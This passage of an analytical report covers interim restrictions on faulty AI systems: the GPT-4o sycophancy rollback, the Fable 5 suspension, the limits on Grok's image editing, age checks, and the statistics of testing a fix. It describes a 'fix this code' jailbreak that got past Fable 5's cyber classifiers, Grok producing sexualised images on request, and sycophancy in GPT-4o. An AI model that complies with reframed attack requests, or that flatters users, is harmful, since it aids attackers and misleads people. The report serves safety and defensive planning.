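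The edit would have been a poor substitute for the rollback, since half the daily harm would have continued. A partial measure can also reduce complaints enough that managers think the problem is over. OpenAI avoided this by starting the rollback the next day.

### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

The Fable 5 case was harder because the developer and the government disagreed about whether there was a serious problem. Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June together with Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Only a small group of trusted organisations could use Mythos 5, to defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for the public, and Anthropic deliberately set its cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, a much larger safety margin than in any earlier launch. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's early data showed that at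 least 95 per cent of sessions ran without falling back to a weaker model.

Within days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, reported a way around the safeguards. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic had asked to review the researchers' paper, described the method in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave the model software with known or deliberately planted flaws. It refused to review the code for security issues but complied when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for weaknesses. Anthropic later added that in one case the model had produced code showing how to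 exploit a flaw.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies also contacted officials. Amazon has said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details.

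Accounts of the next day conflict. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the government then acted "reluctantly" (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company. A source at Anthropic said the government phoned at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. Much of this comes from unnamed people with an interest in how the events are portrayed.

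The order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon and required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes this use of export controls as unprecedented. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, and they were offline by about 10 p.m. The technology site Techzine questioned whether the company was unable to verify identities or merely unwilling. Even a willing company would have struggled to check all its users in one evening.

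Nobody disputed that the technique worked, so the argument was mainly about H. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass narrow and said that other public models could find the same minor flaws without a bypass. In Anthropic's later tests, GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and the company's own Claude Opus 4.8 found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit. About 100 security professionals made a similar argument in an open letter and added that the suspension took a useful tool away from defenders.

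Officials told Axios that they did not regard other models as national security threats, because none had reached Mythos's level. Anthropic seems to have been judging what this technique had produced, while officials were worried about what the underlying model could do if someone got further past the safeguards. A narrow bypass is some evidence that a broader one exists, though Anthropic replied that thousands of hours of testing had not found one.

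The government may also have had other information. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) relays a report that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the bypass. The basis for this suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he said there had been no interagency review and the law did not require one. Senator Mark Warner, quoted in CyberScoop, questioned whether security was the real motive, given the administration's hostility to Anthropic, which had already been in a dispute with the Pentagon.

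British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the United Kingdom were using Fable 5 when it was suspended. They had had it for only three days, so few can have depended on it heavily, and Anthropic's other models kept working. The same suspension a year later would probably have disrupted users' work far more.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, while Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but it came back first because Anthropic knew who its users were. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier on the reported technique. The government withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for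 security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models. The Commerce Department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to do so.

Anthropic says the classifier blocks over 99 per cent of attempts with the reported technique, but that figure doesn't measure how much harm the fix prevents. Blocked requests now go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same flaws. Moussouris argued in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that attackers would use other models, while defenders would lose time whenever the classifier interrupted ordinary debugging. If she is right, the fix slowed defenders and had almost no benefit. Anthropic reports that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. That is evidence about how hard the safeguards are to bypass, but it doesn't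 address her objection.

A temporary measure between doing nothing and suspending the model might have served both sides better. Anthropic was already sending almost all biology questions to a weaker model, and it could perhaps have done the same with requests to repair code while it trained the classifier. Programmers would have lost much of the model's value for a few weeks, but everyone else could have kept using it as before. It is unclear whether officials would have accepted this, and Anthropic would have needed a way to do it within hours.

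### What has to be ready beforehand

OpenAI could return to the earlier GPT-4o within about a day because it still had a working copy. A developer that wants this option has to keep the old weights and the system prompt, classifiers and software that ran with them. It also needs enough computing capacity to serve the old version to everyone, and a record of what changed between versions. Without that record, engineers may restore the old model but leave in place the prompt or classifier that caused the fault.

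The other measures need controls that someone has already tested. Microsoft recommends that teams have at least one containment action they can carry out within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting to learn the cause, and that they rehearse an AI-specific incident at least once a year. In a 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic said it had developed a range of rapid responses to jailbreaks with different trade-offs. None of this preparation gave it a way to restrict access by nationality, so all of its users lost access to the model because of an order that covered only some of them.

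Someone also needs the authority to use the switches at any hour, since faults may need a response at night or on a weekend. OpenAI, for example, changed its prompt late on a Sunday. One sensible arrangement would let the engineer on duty edit the instructions or restrict a feature for up to 24 hours, and require a named executive or deputy to approve a suspension. Naming these people matters more in a case like Fable 5, in which the chief executive was negotiating with several officials in one afternoon, than it does for small faults. For such cases the think tank CNAS (2026) has proposed that the government set up its own standing process to receive jailbreak reports, assess their severity and choose a proportionate response.

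An interim measure also needs a deadline for review. Once the immediate danger has passed, the engineers move on to other work, and users may have no way to get back what they lost. If the restriction on medicines had a 72-hour deadline, the named decision-maker would have to renew it with a stated reason, replace it with a narrower one or lift it by then. The restriction should stay in place until someone makes that decision, because the harm could resume if it lapsed automatically.

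The condition for lifting the measure must also be achievable. Herrera and Nolan describe press accounts in which officials insisted on safeguards for Fable 5 that nobody could bypass. Many specialists think no current model can meet that condition, and the suspension might never have ended under it. Anthropic could at least deliver a classifier that blocks one known technique and promise to look for others.

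### When a rollback does not help

A rollback removes only the harm that the new version added. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the April update. After restoring the earlier, less sycophantic version, it was still testing further fixes and revising its training and system prompts.

The old version may also lack fixes that came with the new one. Suppose the medicines chatbot's update introduced 200 dangerous conversations a day but also stopped 150 a day in which the old model gave wrong doses for children. A rollback would reduce the total by only 50 a day, and children would be at risk again. Keeping the new model and restricting its answers about stopping medicines might be better, even if the restriction missed some cases. This problem becomes more likely the longer the fault goes undetected, because developers keep adding fixes to the faulty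 version.

Changes customers have made to their own systems can also make a rollback harder. After five weeks, they may have rewritten their instructions for the new model, saved data in a format the old one cannot read, or connected the new model to tools the old one cannot operate. Suddenly returning to the old model to correct a chatbot's advice could then break a clinic's booking system. If the developer knows which customers are affected, it could keep the new version running for them with an extra filter and roll back everyone else.

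Sometimes there is no safe earlier version to return to. The bypass in Fable 5 had existed since launch, so Anthropic had no older release of the model without it. Customers could use Opus 4.8 instead, but it could also find the flaws described in Amazon's report. Moving customers to Opus 4.8 therefore reduced the danger only to the extent that Fable 5 could do worse things than Amazon had demonstrated.

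## Choosing between targeted and blanket restrictions

A developer that decides to restrict its system must also decide how much to restrict and for whom. A blanket restriction applies to everyone, or to a whole subject or feature, regardless of the individual case, while a targeted one applies only to the users, requests, places or features the developer judges risky. Most restrictions are broad in some respects and narrow in others.

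In the invented case of the medicines chatbot, the developer could narrow the restriction by user, exempting pharmacists, or by subject, so that the chatbot declines questions about stopping a medicine but still explains what the medicine does. It could restrict a single feature, such as a voice version in which users can't easily reread an answer. It could also apply the restriction only in countries whose regulators have objected, or only for the three weeks until the retrained model is ready.

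A developer can target a restriction only if it can tell which cases the restriction covers, which is why an order about foreign nationals led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for everyone. Time limits are easy to enforce, and a user's internet address usually reveals their country, although people can disguise it. Restricting a model by subject requires a classifier that reads each request, and classifiers make mistakes.

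### Weighing missed harm against lost service

A targeted measure is better than a blanket one when the harm it fails to prevent is smaller than the benefit it preserves. As an invented example, suppose a system receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and a classifier blocks 90 per cent of the harmful requests and 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

| Measure | Harmful requests missed per day | Harmless requests stopped per day |
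|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 |
| Classifier | 10 | 99,999 |
| Blanket block | 0 | 9,999,900 |

The blanket block stops 10 harmful requests that the classifier would miss, but it also stops 9,899,901 more harmless ones. The classifier is therefore the better choice unless one missed harm matters more than about 990,000 wrongly blocked requests. Compared with doing nothing, the classifier prevents 90 harms but blocks 99,999 harmless requests, or about 1,111 for each harm prevented. If one harm matters less than that many wrongly blocked requests, the developer should leave the system alone.

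In general, let M be the number of harmful requests and N the number of harmless ones. Let r be the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, f the share of harmless ones it wrongly blocks, and h the number of wrongly blocked requests that are as bad as one missed harm. The classifier is the best of the three options when

f × N / (r × M) < h < (1 − f) × N / ((1 − r) × M)

The two error rates affect different ends of this range. If the classifier caught 99 per cent of harmful requests instead of 90, it would miss one a day, and the upper limit would rise tenfold to 9.9 million. Halving the false positive rate would hardly change the upper limit, but it would cut the lower one from 1,111 to about 556. A developer tempted to block everything should first try to catch more harmful requests, while one whose users are complaining about needless refusals should try to reduce false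 positives.

Although this classifier is fairly accurate, only 90 of the 100,089 requests it blocks each day, about 1 in 1,100, are harmful. A developer that suspended accounts after a single flag would mostly suspend innocent users.

The range changes greatly if the developer first narrows the subject. About 100,000 of the medicines chatbot's daily conversations mention medicines, and 200 of those contain the dangerous advice. A classifier with the same error rates, applied only to these conversations, would miss 20 bad ones and wrongly block 998. Refusing to discuss medicines at all, which is a blanket restriction for patients but doesn't affect people asking about other subjects, would stop all 200 dangerous conversations but also 99,800 harmless ones. The complete refusal is better if one piece of dangerous advice is worse than about 4,900 unanswered questions about medicines, and some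 doctors might judge that it is.

Sending blocked requests to a weaker model also reduces the value lost to broad measures. If the weaker model's answer keeps 80 per cent of the value of the original, each wrongly blocked request loses only a fifth of its value. In the first example, the blanket measure would then become worthwhile once one missed harm was as bad as losing about 198,000 requests completely. This assumes the weaker model can't do the same harm.

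### When efficacy is uncertain

The developer rarely knows exactly what share of harmful requests a new classifier will catch. Suppose it is equally likely to catch 80 per cent or all of them. It would then miss either 20 harmful requests a day or none, an average of 10, the same as if it were known to catch 90 per cent. If the developer has to choose once, and every miss does the same harm, only the average matters, so the threshold for a blanket block is still about 990,000.

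The spread matters when harm isn't proportional to the number of missed requests. If hospitals could cope with 10 poisonings a day but not with 20, a classifier that might miss 20 would be worse than one that reliably missed 10. A wider spread can also reduce the risk. Suppose that each missed request has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a second catastrophe would add little to the harm of the first. A classifier that always missed 10 requests a day would have about a 65 per cent chance of allowing a catastrophe on a given day. One that missed either none or 20 would have about a 44 per cent chance, because half the time it would miss nothing. The developer should choose the blanket block because both probabilities are intolerable, not because the second classifier is less predictable.

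Uncertainty also has some value if the developer can find out which case applies and switch restrictions. Suppose one missed harm is as bad as 800,000 wrongly blocked requests. The table shows the daily loss in millions of wrongly blocked requests.

| What the classifier catches | Cost of the classifier | Cost of a blanket block | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 16.1 | 10.0 | Blanket block |
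| 100 per cent | 0.1 | 10.0 | Classifier |
| Unknown (average of the two) | 8.1 | 10.0 | Classifier |

A developer that must choose without knowing how well the classifier works should use it, at an expected cost of 8.1 million a day. If the developer could find out first, the cost would be either 10 million or 0.1 million a day, averaging about 5 million, so finding out would save about 3 million a day. Finding out would save nothing if the developer already knew that the classifier catches exactly 90 per cent. The case for using the blanket block during the investigation is stronger if the harm is irreversible.

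The classifier also works less well against people who try to get around it, because they can reword a blocked request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of getting through, a person who tried ten times would have a 65 per cent chance of succeeding. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer can suspend accounts that keep trying, but a test on old requests would still overstate how well the classifier worked against such people. The medicines chatbot has less of this problem, because its users are not trying to get dangerous advice. People who do want the harmful result may not need to reword anything if another part of the product has no restriction.

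### The limits on Grok's image editing

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had this weakness in January 2026. Users of X, the social network xAI owns, could publicly ask Grok's account to alter a photograph. In late December they began asking it to undress women and children in real photos, and the account posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that it posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

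Conger and colleagues used two AI models to sort 525,000 of these images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 41 per cent of all the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk had sued in 2023, used a broader definition that included men and children. From a random sample of 20,000 images, it estimated that 65 per cent of the total, or about 3 million, were sexualised. It found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample and extrapolated a total of about 23,000. Given the sampling error, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 18,000 to 28,000, and this range doesn't account for any errors in classification.

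X first limited image generation to paying subscribers, on 8 January according to Conger and colleagues. This narrowed access by user, but paying for a subscription is weak evidence that someone won't misuse the tool. According to TechSpot, the presumed reasoning was that subscribers would be less likely to make something they shouldn't because X has their names and card details. The number of images fell significantly. Critics quoted in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) called the step "insulting" and "not effective". Anyone could also easily get around the limit by using the separate Grok app, which still made images without payment and did not post them publicly.

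On 14 January X added restrictions by subject and country. According to the company statement in DW's report, Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for subscribers. X also blocked users from generating such images on the network in countries where they were illegal. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Rules about particular garments are easier to write than rules about humiliating someone without consent, but users can easily avoid them by asking for similar clothing. The new limits did not cover Grok's app or website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

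| Date in 2026 | Restriction | Narrowed by | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Image tools on X for subscribers only | User, feature | Subscribers; the separate app and website |
| 14 January | No editing of real people into revealing clothes by Grok's X account | Subject, feature | Other suggestive clothing; the app and website |
| 14 January | No generation of such images on X where they are illegal | Subject, place | Other countries; the app and website |
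| By 14 October | No pornographic content in the separate Grok service for UK users | Subject, place | Other countries |

Outside checks soon found that people could still make sexualised images with Grok. Desmarais (2026) reported a think tank's finding that an overwhelming majority of the user-generated Grok content it analysed in mid-January showed nudity or sexual activity. Because this finding is a proportion, it doesn't show whether the number of such images had fallen. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes a Reuters test in which nine reporters submitted clothed photos of themselves and each other and asked for provocative or degrading versions. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests, or 82 per cent. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable.

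Reuters repeated the exercise on 27 and 28 January, and Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests, or 67 per cent. Reuters could not determine whether xAI had changed anything. If the requests were comparable and independent, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so it is weak evidence of improvement. The first tests also began on the day X announced its restrictions, and some may have preceded them. Not every failure to produce the requested image was a sign that a safeguard was working. Grok described the request as inappropriate in only seven cases, and at other times gave no reply, a generic error or a picture of a different person.

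These results are compatible with the sharp fall in public images. Reuters measured how Grok responded to people who deliberately asked for harmful pictures, whereas the fall on X reflects how many people asked and how many images became public. X seems to have greatly reduced the public display of these pictures, which was part of the harm to the people shown, but the tests suggest it did much less to stop individuals from making the pictures. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused every identical or near-identical request from Reuters, so xAI could probably have blocked far more requests without switching off image editing.

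Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January and three days later called the new measures "a welcome development". Malaysia and the Philippines had imposed blanket restrictions by blocking Grok nationwide, but lifted them after X's announcement. The European Commission was more cautious and opened an investigation on 26 January.

British law had a gap in nearly the same place as X's restrictions. In its update of 3 February, Ofcom (2026) said that the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot's images if users can share them with each other on the service, if the chatbot found them by searching the internet, or if they are pornographic. For pornography, the only duty is to check users' ages, so Ofcom could not investigate whether the separate Grok service was creating illegal images. Private images are also much harder for outsiders to count than public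 posts, so if users moved to the app, neither Conger and colleagues' figures nor Ofcom's investigation would have captured the move.

Later checks found more gaps. On 17 February Ofcom announced an audit in which its researchers would test X and Grok using accounts and devices it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert. In June IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found such images still on Grok's platform. By October Ofcom had found that some X accounts could open pornographic material without proving their age, and it reported that X had since changed this. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reported that the company had placed further limits on the separate Grok service, only in the United Kingdom, about nine months after X's first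 restriction.

The calculation above suggests that a temporary blanket block would have been reasonable here. Conger and colleagues estimate that Grok posted about 1.8 million sexualised images of women and 2.6 million other images. Blocking all of these would have stopped fewer than two other images for each sexualised one. Some of the sexualised images may have been harmless, for instance because the woman shown had asked for them. But even if only a tenth were harmful, the block would have stopped about 23 harmless images for each harmful one, compared with roughly 100,000 in the invented example. X could have switched off edits to photos of real people in every version of Grok and restored them once its narrower safeguards had passed a test like Reuters'.

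Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, argues that the company should have anticipated the problem. European law requires large platforms to assess the risks of their services, but X's three annual reports never mentioned Grok, which X had built into its network. According to internal documents Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A team that small would struggle to build and test a precise classifier, but it could switch off a feature. When the European Union's ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in December 2026, the Commission had still not reached a decision on X, and Vergnolle asked whether enforcing existing rules would have been better than adding new ones.

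### Restrictions based on age

Character.AI restricted a group of users instead of a type of request. Its service lets people talk with AI characters, and several lawsuits had accused the company of endangering children. On 29 October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chats by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that until then they could chat for two hours a day at first, and for less as the deadline approached. The company promised them other activities, such as making videos and stories with the characters. The measure is targeted by age, but it blocks all open-ended chats for those users, including harmless ones.

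A ban this broad makes sense if the harm comes from a long attachment to a character. A classifier that reads one message at a time could allow every message in a relationship that was isolating a teenager, because none of them would look dangerous alone. The gradual reduction gave attached users some time to adjust, but the company knowingly left teenagers exposed to the remaining risk for almost four weeks.

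The ban depends on knowing who is under 18. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* reported that the company would combine its own age-estimating model with outside services such as Persona, which verifies identities. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that child safety advocates praised the decision, but that the announcement raised questions about the age checks and wider harms from chatbots. The ban also does nothing for adults, who can become attached to a character too. eSafety, the Australian online safety regulator, tells parents in its guide that under-18s can no longer have these chats, but this only describes the company's rule. The age checks would have to be tested to show whether they work.

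Suppose, for illustration, that the checks identify 80 per cent of the teenagers, and a quarter of those take the same conversations to another company's chatbot. The ban would remove at most 60 per cent of the harm (0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6). It could remove less if the teenagers who most want to keep talking are also the best at getting past the checks.

OpenAI uses a milder restriction based on a similar guess. On 20 January 2026, it announced in *Our approach to age prediction* that ChatGPT would estimate whether an account belonged to someone under 18. According to The Decoder, the signals include the times of day when someone uses the service, how long the account has existed, and the age the user gave at signup. If the system classifies the user as a minor, ChatGPT blocks material such as graphic violence, sexual roleplay and depictions of self-harm, but the user can go on chatting. A misclassified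 adult can prove their age with a selfie. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds that a prediction can change, so a long-standing adult account may suddenly get the teenage protections.

OpenAI did not publish error rates with the announcement, so outsiders could not calculate how many people the system would misclassify. An invented example shows why both error rates matter. If 100,000 of 1 million users are under 18, and the system identifies 90 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of the adults, it would miss 10,000 minors and flag 45,000 adults. One in three flagged users would be an adult. That share is far lower than in the example of rare harmful requests, because minors are a tenth of these users, while harmful requests were one in 100,000. If 30,000 of the flagged adults then proved their age, the other 15,000 would remain restricted.

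For most of those adults, the loss would be small. The 10,000 missed teenagers are a bigger concern, especially as the adult version becomes less restricted. The Decoder notes that OpenAI introduced age prediction after announcing that adults would get some material it had previously blocked. Before that change, a missed teenager would have had the same restrictions as everyone else, but afterwards they could see the newly permitted material, so the same error rate would allow more harm.

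Restrictions and warnings aimed at young people can also affect older people. In 2003 and 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration warned that antidepressants might increase suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents. Lu and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* in 2014 that, by the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use was about 31 per cent below its earlier trend among adolescents, 24 per cent below among young adults and almost 15 per cent below among older adults, although the warnings were not about adults. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs rose among adolescents and young adults, which the researchers treated as a sign of more suicide attempts, but deaths by suicide did not change. Critics replied that these poisonings are a poor measure of suicide attempts and that other records showed no increase. Press coverage may also have had more influence than the warnings.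 The evidence that antidepressant use changed among older adults is therefore stronger than the evidence that anyone came to harm. A developer that restricted an AI system for teenagers and studied the effects only on teenagers would miss a similar change among adults.

### Exempting verified users

A developer can also keep a broad block in place and exempt people whose identity and purpose it has checked. This helps most with dual-use requests, which can serve both legitimate work and attacks. Anthropic classifies cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 as prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use or benign. The high-risk category includes breaking into a system to test its defences and writing code that exploits a flaw. Security professionals do both every day, and they differ from attackers in who they are and whether the system's owner has given permission. A classifier given only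 the request can't reliably determine either. Anthropic therefore expects to block high-risk requests until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts.

Beneficial and dangerous work in biology can overlap. As Anthropic explains, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating parts of snake venom that make blood pressure collapse, and making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a near-blanket block on biology requests because a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It has since narrowed the block but still sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model, so professional biologists can't use Fable 5 for much of their work. It has also introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to several other Claude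 models with looser biology safeguards.

Suppose a biology block stops 100,000 harmless requests a day, including 40,000 from professionals whom the developer could verify. Exempting those professionals would restore their requests. If one harmful request a day then got through from a verified account, the exemption would be worthwhile only if the harm were smaller than the benefit of the 40,000 ordinary requests. It clearly would not be worthwhile if the harmful request helped someone build a biological weapon. Verified users should therefore still face some restrictions, and the developer has to guard against stolen accounts, because accounts that unlock more of the model are more valuable to attackers.

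People with the most to gain from harmful access may also be good at passing identity checks. A government weapons programme can employ real scientists and set up a plausible company. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Identity checks are probably better at stopping amateurs and helping to trace misuse afterwards than at stopping a well-funded state.

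Verification can be unfair to people who do legitimate work without the usual credentials. A large drug company can easily prove what it does, but a student, an independent security researcher or a small laboratory in a country the developer knows little about may struggle to. If the best models are much better than the alternatives, verification could widen established institutions' existing advantage. The developer could accept references from other researchers as well as proof of employment, allow appeals and publish how many applicants from each country it rejects. These steps cost money, and accepting more kinds of evidence also gives impostors more options for forgery.

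Verification also reduces the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* reported that OpenAI acknowledged its age measures, which may require some users to show ID, are a "privacy compromise for adults". People ask chatbots about illnesses, sex and unpublished research, and many would be more reluctant if the company could link the questions to their passport. An outside firm could check the document and tell the developer only that the user is an adult or a biologist. The developer would then hold less sensitive information, but users would have to trust the outside firm, and a leak there could affect customers of many companies at once.

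Identity checks have some expert support, depending on the harm. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 specialists to rate 27 measures. About 70 per cent agreed that screening customers' identities would reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but only about 40 per cent thought it would reduce harmful bias and discrimination. This makes sense because a biased model, unlike a weapon, can harm people without a malicious user. The survey collected opinions rather than testing the measures, and it asked respondents to assume that companies would carry them out well.

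The medicines chatbot falls between these cases. Its harm comes from the model's mistake, so checking that users mean well would not prevent it. But checking whether someone is a pharmacist could help, because a pharmacist is much more likely to notice wrong advice. The developer could restore answers about medicines to verified pharmacists first and ask them to report any mistakes they find.

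## Testing a fix before release

While an interim measure limits the harm, engineers can test the fix they hope will replace it, which for the medicines chatbot is the retrained model. They should run the quickest tests first, so that they don't run a month of trials on a fix that fails on the original complaint.

### Reproducing the failure and varying it

The engineers first reproduce the failure on the faulty version, then run the same conversation on the fixed one. They need the system prompt, stored memories and tools from the original conversation, because the failure may depend on them. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so one good answer proves little. Suppose the old model gave the dangerous advice in one in five attempts at a question. A fix that did nothing would still pass a single attempt 80 per cent of the time, but would pass 20 in a row only about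 1 per cent of the time.

If the engineers trained the new model on all 40 bad examples they collected, it may have learned those answers and little else. They could instead train on 25 and keep 15 for testing. They should also try variants, such as a different medicine, a misspelt brand name, another language, or a question late in a long conversation. A language model can write thousands of these.

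Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, measured how well fixes built from such variants carry over to new cases. They took one successful example of each of six jailbreak methods, had a language model write up to 1,000 similar attacks for each, and used the results to retrain a filter that screens users' requests. On average across three models, including GPT-4o, the filter cut the success rate of the same kinds of attack by 99.6 per cent and that of modified versions it had not seen by 93.6 per cent. About 0.4 per cent of the original success rate remained in the first test and 6.4 per cent in the second, a sixteenfold difference due only to the choice of test cases. Filters based on text patterns also worked well against the familiar attacks but lost more of their effect against the modified ones.

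Those models and attacks are now old, but companies have started to use the approach commercially. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the Chinese security company Sangfor has used since April 2026 to update a small safety classifier. Staff confirm each new threat, then the system writes about 4,000 training examples and retrains the classifier. By the company's figures, an update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours manually. The system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats in two months without staff taking over. With only 15 cases, its long-run success rate could plausibly be as low as 68 per cent. Sangfor also set the standard that each update had to meet itself.

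### How many clean trials are enough

If a fix fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 40 | 7 per cent |
| 300 | 1 per cent |
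| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,500,000 | 1 in 500,000 |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

Rare faults need very large tests. The medicines chatbot gave its dangerous advice in 1 of 50,000 conversations, so the unfixed model would have a 5 per cent chance of completing 150,000 random conversations without a failure. To show that the retrained model had removed at least 90 per cent of the fault, the engineers would need 1.5 million conversations without a failure. If they test only conversations that mention medicines, where 1 in 500 was bad, they need 15,000. But a fix that removed 95 per cent of the fault would still fail about 1.5 times in 15,000 conversations, so it would probably not pass a test that allows no failures. The engineers should plan for a larger test than the minimum and expect a few failures.

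The 3/n rule assumes that trials are independent and that they resemble the cases the developer cares about. Prompts written by the developer usually meet neither condition. Suppose engineers make 300 prompts by filling in ten templates in thirty ways each. If all the prompts from one template pass or fail together, the test contains only ten trials, and the upper bound is 26 per cent instead of 1. More generally, when prompts come in groups of m and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of trials is roughly

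n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 prompts are worth about 19.

Developers can make tests for accidental faults more representative of real use by sampling real conversations. This doesn't work for attacks, because attackers look for cases the engineers didn't imagine, keep whatever works and may share it. The average failure rate on the developer's own prompts is therefore a poor guide to whether someone will eventually find a way around the fix. Measuring how much skilled effort it takes to find one is more useful.

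### The claim of over 99 per cent

Anthropic says that its new classifier for Fable 5 blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases. The figure also appears in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) and *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* (The Decoder), but in both cases it comes from the company, so only one measurement supports it.

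About 300 independent attempts without a failure would support the claim, as would 1,000 attempts with no more than four failures. But the percentage doesn't measure how varied the attempts were. A thousand rewordings of Amazon's prompts would be much weaker evidence than a thousand attempts by people who understood the technique and were trying to get it past the new filter. If the classifier generalised about as well as the best one Peng and colleagues tested, it could stop over 99 per cent of attempts in the reported form but only about 94 per cent of modified ones.

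Even with a 1 per cent failure rate, someone who made 69 independent attempts would have a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The claim also covers only one technique. The Decoder quotes Anthropic's view that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

### Attacking the fix

Developers pay people to try to bypass a safety fix so they can find out how much effort it takes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one such test. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and used a language model to generate examples from it for training two classifiers. One checked users' requests and the other checked the protected model's answers as it produced them. The company invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get detailed answers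 to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total, and nobody found a single method that worked on all ten questions.

The prototype was unusable as a product because it refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic. The test also revealed a software error outside the classifiers, which a test of the classifiers alone would have missed. The error let up to 128 more tokens through after a classifier had flagged an answer, and one participant who seemed to have succeeded had benefited from it.

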